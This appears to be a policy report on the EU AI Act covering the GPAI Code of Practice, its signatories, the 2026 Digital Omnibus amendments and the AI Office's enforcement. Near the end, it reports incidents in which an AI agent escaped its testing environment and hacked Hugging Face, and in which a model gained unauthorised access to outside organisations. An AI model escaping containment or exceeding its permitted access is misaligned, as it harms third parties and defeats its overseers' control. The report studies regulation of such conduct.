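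After release, the company monitors the model and reports serious incidents. The time limit runs from when it learns of the model's involvement:

| Incident | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

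Updates follow at least every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices". The chapter sets demanding requirements for process but leaves important decisions to the companies. Each signatory must justify the risk levels it sets, but the code contains no common limit, so two companies could reach different decisions about the same model. Companies also do not need the AI Office's approval before releasing a model.

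### Reactions to the final text

Marcelin and Apraxine report that some technology companies thought the code went beyond the Act, while others saw the final version as an improvement. The trade association CCIA Europe called the code's burden disproportionate. Google signed, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, worried about departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets.

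Meta refused to sign the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said on 18 July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures far beyond the scope of the Act. Parts of the code do add to the Act's wording. Article 55 requires model evaluation but not outside evaluators, and it does not mention a company's "risk culture", to which the code devotes a measure. However, lawmakers wanted the code to turn general duties into specific practices, and a company that finds a practice excessive can choose another way to comply. Meta's objection is strongest where the AI Office uses the code as a benchmark for companies that have not signed it.

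Civil society groups and rights-holders acknowledged improvements but remained dissatisfied. COMMUNIA welcomed some of the changes that worried rights-holders. It had opposed an early plan for filters to block AI output similar to protected works, because the filters could also block lawful uses. The final code requires proportionate safeguards against output that unlawfully reproduces training content.

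Benifei and McNamara, the co-chairs of Parliament's working group, welcomed the code on 16 July. According to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*, they considered it practical and timely, as it came shortly before the GPAI duties began.

### Signatories and the taskforce

On 1 August 2025 Kroet reported 26 initial signatories, including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. A newsletter, *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), counted 29 in February 2026. By September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code. The Commission's page does not explain the fall, but the companies no longer listed are small. Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI remain. Elon Musk's xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means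 that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta is still absent, as are the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

The signatories meet in a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to work out how to apply the code consistently. At the second meeting they discussed copyright, including ways to prevent infringing output, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances AI copyright safeguards through GPAI taskforce discussions*. The third meeting covered how to forecast when models will reach more dangerous levels of capability.

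The fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, discussed companies' freedom to set their own risk levels. Some safety frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses that let a company change its approach if a competitor releases a capable but potentially unsafe model. The reasoning is that one more such model adds little danger once a similar one is available. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful developer can lower the standard for all of them. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the AI Office insisted that companies use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards.

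The AI Office has promised to review the code at least every two years, so the first review is due by the summer of 2027. The European Commission will invite existing signatories to sign any revised version, which will not bind them automatically.

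## Simplification, delay and the enforcement of the Act, September 2025 to December 2026

On 3 July 2025, a week before the code of practice came out, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked the Commission to pause the Act's main remaining duties for two years. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier rejected the request the next day. The duties for GPAI models began in August, but in November the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems.

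### Competitiveness as a priority

The political mood had been changing since 2024, when Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote a report on EU competitiveness for the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. Draghi warned that excessive regulation can hold companies back, citing as an example the unclear overlap between the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The new Commission then made competitiveness one of its priorities for 2024 to 2029.

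The September 2025 briefing *Making Europe an AI continent* covers the action plan that the Commission published that April, which adds investment, computing infrastructure and skills to the existing rules. Niestadt found the EU still far from leading the world in AI and attributed this to a fragmented single market, limited private investment, and dependence on foreign cloud services and chips. All three problems are older than the AI Act, so changing the Act would not remove them.

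In *Simplifying EU digital laws for competitiveness*, Marcelin explains companies' complaints. A firm that handles personal data, makes connected devices and provides a GPAI model may have to comply with the GDPR, the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act. Each law has its own deadlines, reporting procedures and authorities, and member states sometimes add further requirements.

Marcelin nevertheless doubts that simplification alone would do much for innovation, and cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford. Bradford points out that Europe had very little technology regulation before 2010, yet produced no equivalent of Google or Meta, which both started in the United States in that period. Regulation was therefore probably not the main obstacle. Experts more often blame the lack of a true digital single market and of a unified capital market. This is a good reply to the claim that regulation explains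 Europe's whole technology gap, but it does not show that today's rules do no harm, since a start-up can lack both capital and compliance staff.

The note appeared on the EPRS blog on 20 November 2025, the day after the Commission published its bill, but still described the bill as "reportedly expected" on 19 November.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The Commission said the bill was needed because the standards were late and member states had been slow to name their authorities. Under its plan, the high-risk rules would apply only after the Commission had confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available. They would take effect six months after that confirmation for Annex III systems and 12 months after it for AI in regulated products, with final deadlines in case the confirmation never came.

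The Council and Parliament both preferred fixed dates. Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees adopted their report on 18 March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) summarised the report for MEPs before the plenary vote. Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 26 March and reached a deal with the Council on 7 May. It approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The regulation entered into force on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), six days before the rules for Annex III systems were originally due to apply.

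EPRS has added the June vote to Niestadt's blog summary, but the summary's opening paragraph still describes the March vote as upcoming. The table compares the positions in Niestadt's March papers with the official text from the Council of the European Union.

| Subject | Commission, November 2025 | Council, March 2026 | Parliament's committees, March 2026 | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk dates | Depend on compliance tools; at the latest 2 December 2027 (Annex III) and 2 August 2028 (products) | Fixed: 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Same as Council | Same as Council |
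| AI literacy | Duty moves from companies to the Commission and member states | Niestadt reports no change | Companies support staff literacy; public bodies promote it | Companies must support staff literacy but need not guarantee any level |
| Registering systems that providers judge not high-risk | Abolished | Kept, simplified | Kept, simplified | Kept, with two items fewer on the form |
| Sensitive data for correcting bias | Allowed exceptionally for all AI systems and models | Only where strictly necessary | Conditions reworded | All systems and models, only where strictly necessary |
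| Marking AI-generated content (systems on the market before 2 August 2026) | Six months' grace | Six months | Three months | Four months, to 2 December 2026 |
| Non-consensual sexual imagery | No ban | Ban, also covering child sexual abuse material | Targeted ban | Both banned from 2 December 2026 |

Providers that use the Act's filter provision to conclude that a system with a listed use is not high-risk must still register it in an EU database. Lawmakers removed two items from the information providers must enter, including the summary of their reasons. A journalist can therefore see that a company claims the exemption, and on which legal condition, but not why it thinks the condition applies. National authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

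To check whether a hiring tool disadvantages an ethnic minority, a company may need to know applicants' ethnicity, which is sensitive data that the GDPR normally forbids it to process. The original Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. The new law extends this exception to organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI. They must first establish that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not work, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias.

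The new ban on sexual imagery covers realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. A provider breaks the ban if it sells a system made to generate such images. It also does so if its system foreseeably and reproducibly generates them and lacks reasonable safeguards, even if the provider calls the system a general tool. A person or organisation using the system breaks the ban only if they intend to make such material.

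### Two products under the new dates

Software that ranks job applicants is an Annex III use. The original Act would have applied the high-risk rules to a company selling it from 2 August 2026, but the final date is 2 December 2027, 16 months later. Under the Commission's version, the rules could have applied earlier, but only if the Commission had confirmed the compliance tools before June 2027. The logging standard is not due until 30 May 2027, so an earlier start was unlikely unless the Commission had accepted guidelines as sufficient. The fixed date probably takes little protection away from applicants, and the company can plan around it.

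The high-risk rules apply to a system that reached the market before their start date only if its design later changes significantly. Until then, the provider may keep selling copies of the same model without meeting the requirements. A ranking tool launched in autumn 2027 and sold to private employers could therefore remain outside the rules for as long as its design stays the same. Without the delay, the company would have had to launch it before August 2026. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

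For software that looks for tumours in medical scans and needs an independent assessment under medical device law, the high-risk rules apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Niestadt's briefing gives only August 2026 as the original date for high-risk rules, which makes the delay for such products look like two years when it is one. The software must still comply with medical device law during the delay.

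The AI Act may also impose fewer requirements on the scanner software. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must adopt delegated acts, which Parliament can veto, to limit particular requirements where product law already gives equal protection. Lawmakers went further for machinery, whose AI requirements will be in the sector's own safety law. Several business organisations had asked for this approach in all regulated sectors, while the Standing Committee of European Doctors warned that changes to medical device law could stop the Act's safeguards from applying.

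### The estimated savings

The Commission estimated that its proposal would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. Niestadt reports three components:

- €222.75 million from the change to AI literacy;
- €68 million to €204 million from the delay to the high-risk rules;
- €2.5 million from extending the lighter rules for small businesses to somewhat larger ones, called small mid-caps.

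These savings add up to €429.25 million with the highest figure for the delay, so the headline total is the best case. With the lowest figure, the total is about €293 million, three-quarters of it from literacy. A delay mostly postpones costs, so businesses cannot expect that part of the saving every year once the rules apply.

Companies cannot save the full amount the Commission estimated for AI literacy, because the estimate assumed the duty would be lifted from them and the final law keeps it in a weaker form. They must "take measures to support" the AI literacy of their staff, whereas the original Act required them to ensure a sufficient level "to their best extent". A bank that trained its employees under the old rule will probably keep a similar course, though it may spend less on tests and records. If companies save nothing on literacy, the Commission's maximum estimate of savings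 falls to €206.75 million.

In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission estimated that compliance would cost a company at most €10,000, according to Niestadt. The Commission has since acknowledged that several of its cost estimates may have been too low.

### The missing impact assessment and the objections

The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment for the omnibus, arguing that the amendments were "technical in nature". Niestadt points out that the Commission's own guidance requires one when a proposal is likely to have major effects, or when there is a choice between policy options. In September 2025, Parliament had also asked for an assessment of every legislative proposal.

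The Commission did have options, such as proposing fixed dates or a shorter registration form instead of none, as the other institutions later did. Its stronger defence is that it had little time, since the Annex III rules were due to apply in less than nine months. That justifies moving quickly on the dates, but the Commission could have put the changes on literacy, registration and sensitive data in a separate bill with a proper assessment.

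BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argued that the digital omnibus proposals went far beyond "targeted modification". It objected to the delay and to the changes on literacy, registration, sensitive data and small mid-caps. In a joint opinion, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor supported the aim of easing the Act's application, but they opposed abolishing registration and weakening the literacy duty, and wanted strict limits on the use of sensitive data. The European Economic and Social Committee broadly backed the bill, but it too thought that a provider's decision that its system was not high-risk should not remain purely internal.

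Industry's best argument was that companies needed standards before the high-risk rules applied. SME United, which represents small businesses, said its members needed practical guidance as well. Without standards and guidance, a small firm would have to pay for its own interpretation of the law and might have to redo the work later. Industry groups disagreed about when the rules should apply. SME United wanted the dates to depend on the standards, and the telecoms associations Connect Europe and GSMA asked for a full year after the standards were published. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, preferred the fixed dates that lawmakers eventually chose.

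The final law included the delay industry had asked for and most of what the data protection authorities wanted on registration and sensitive data. CCIA Europe had also asked for a one-year grace period on content marking, but the law allowed only four months.

### The AI Office and the national authorities

The delay did not affect the GPAI rules, which the Commission enforces itself. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes a hybrid arrangement in which national authorities supervise most AI systems, while the Commission's AI Office, created by a decision of January 2024, has sole authority over GPAI models.

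Each member state needs at least two kinds of authority. A notifying authority approves and monitors the independent bodies that assess high-risk systems before sale. A market surveillance authority checks systems already on the market, and can demand documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. One market surveillance authority in each country must also serve as the single point of contact. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, but in March 2026 the Commission's list contained contact points for only eight of the 27.

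A country with a missing entry may still have a working authority, but companies and other governments will be unsure whom to approach. Marcelin also cites researchers who expect uneven enforcement because the Act relies so heavily on national bodies. Enforcement of the GDPR has varied between countries, even though that regulation has formal procedures that make national authorities cooperate on cross-border cases. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an August article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, still used the March count of eight.

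Three other bodies give advice. The European AI Board helps national authorities coordinate. A scientific panel of independent experts supports the AI Office and, on request, national authorities. An advisory forum includes members from industry, civil society and academia. The forum did not meet until around the start of July 2026, according to the Advertising Information Group's *AIG Newsletter 6 July 2026* (2026), so it had no part in the omnibus negotiations.

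### What the omnibus added to the AI Office's powers

The omnibus extended the AI Office's sole authority from models to some of the products built on them. The Office now supervises AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying GPAI model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. It therefore supervises OpenAI's own chatbot, while national authorities supervise a hiring tool that another company builds on an OpenAI model. National authorities also keep authority over certain sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, regulated products, the administration of justice, and systems that police, border or financial bodies provide.

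For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can demand information, inspect premises in the EU, copy records and make a company's promises legally binding. It can fine companies that break the rules, and it can add penalties for those that refuse to cooperate, of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. When a national authority asks the office to investigate a suspected breach, the office has four months to say whether it will act.

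The office needs staff to use these powers. The new law requires that it have "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the EU budget. Shortly before enforcement began, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that 36 people worked in the unit that evaluates models. Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was expanding the office.

### Enforcement since August 2026

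Until 2 August 2026 the AI Office could only engage informally with GPAI providers, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Since then the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents GPAI providers in the EU, had previously found the office very cooperative. The requests showed that the office now expected companies to have prepared their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the code or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic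 risk received extra questions. The office also opened channels for public complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on GPAI models.

Two incidents that summer led to the AI Office's first major case. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The MEP Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that the companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner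 responsible, confirmed, without naming the two companies, that the office had asked providers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during testing. If the exemption applies, the Commission would have no power over a model that causes damage before its release. But Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale or use. That wording would have little purpose if everything before release were exempt. The Commission's case would be easier if the models involved were already on the EU market, because the exemption would then be much harder to invoke.

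The ban on non-consensual sexual imagery took effect on 2 December 2026, the same day the grace period for marking AI-generated content ended. Breaking the ban carries the Act's highest fines (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). A day after the ban began, nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge the ban. Its success will depend heavily on the national authorities, which are responsible for any such site that runs on another company's model and is not part of a very large platform.
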